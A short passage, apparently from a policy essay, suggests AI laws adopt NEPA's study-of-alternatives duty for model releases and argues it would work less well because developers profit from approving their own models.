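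AI legislators could still borrow NEPA's requirement to study alternatives. A developer would have to compare a full release with a delay, a release to selected users and a release without the most dangerous tools, and explain its choice before launch. This would take far less than two years, because the developer has already run most of the tests. But a duty to think carefully is likely to achieve less here than in environmental law, because an agency that approves a railway is supposed to serve the public, while a developer that approves its own model expects to earn money from it.
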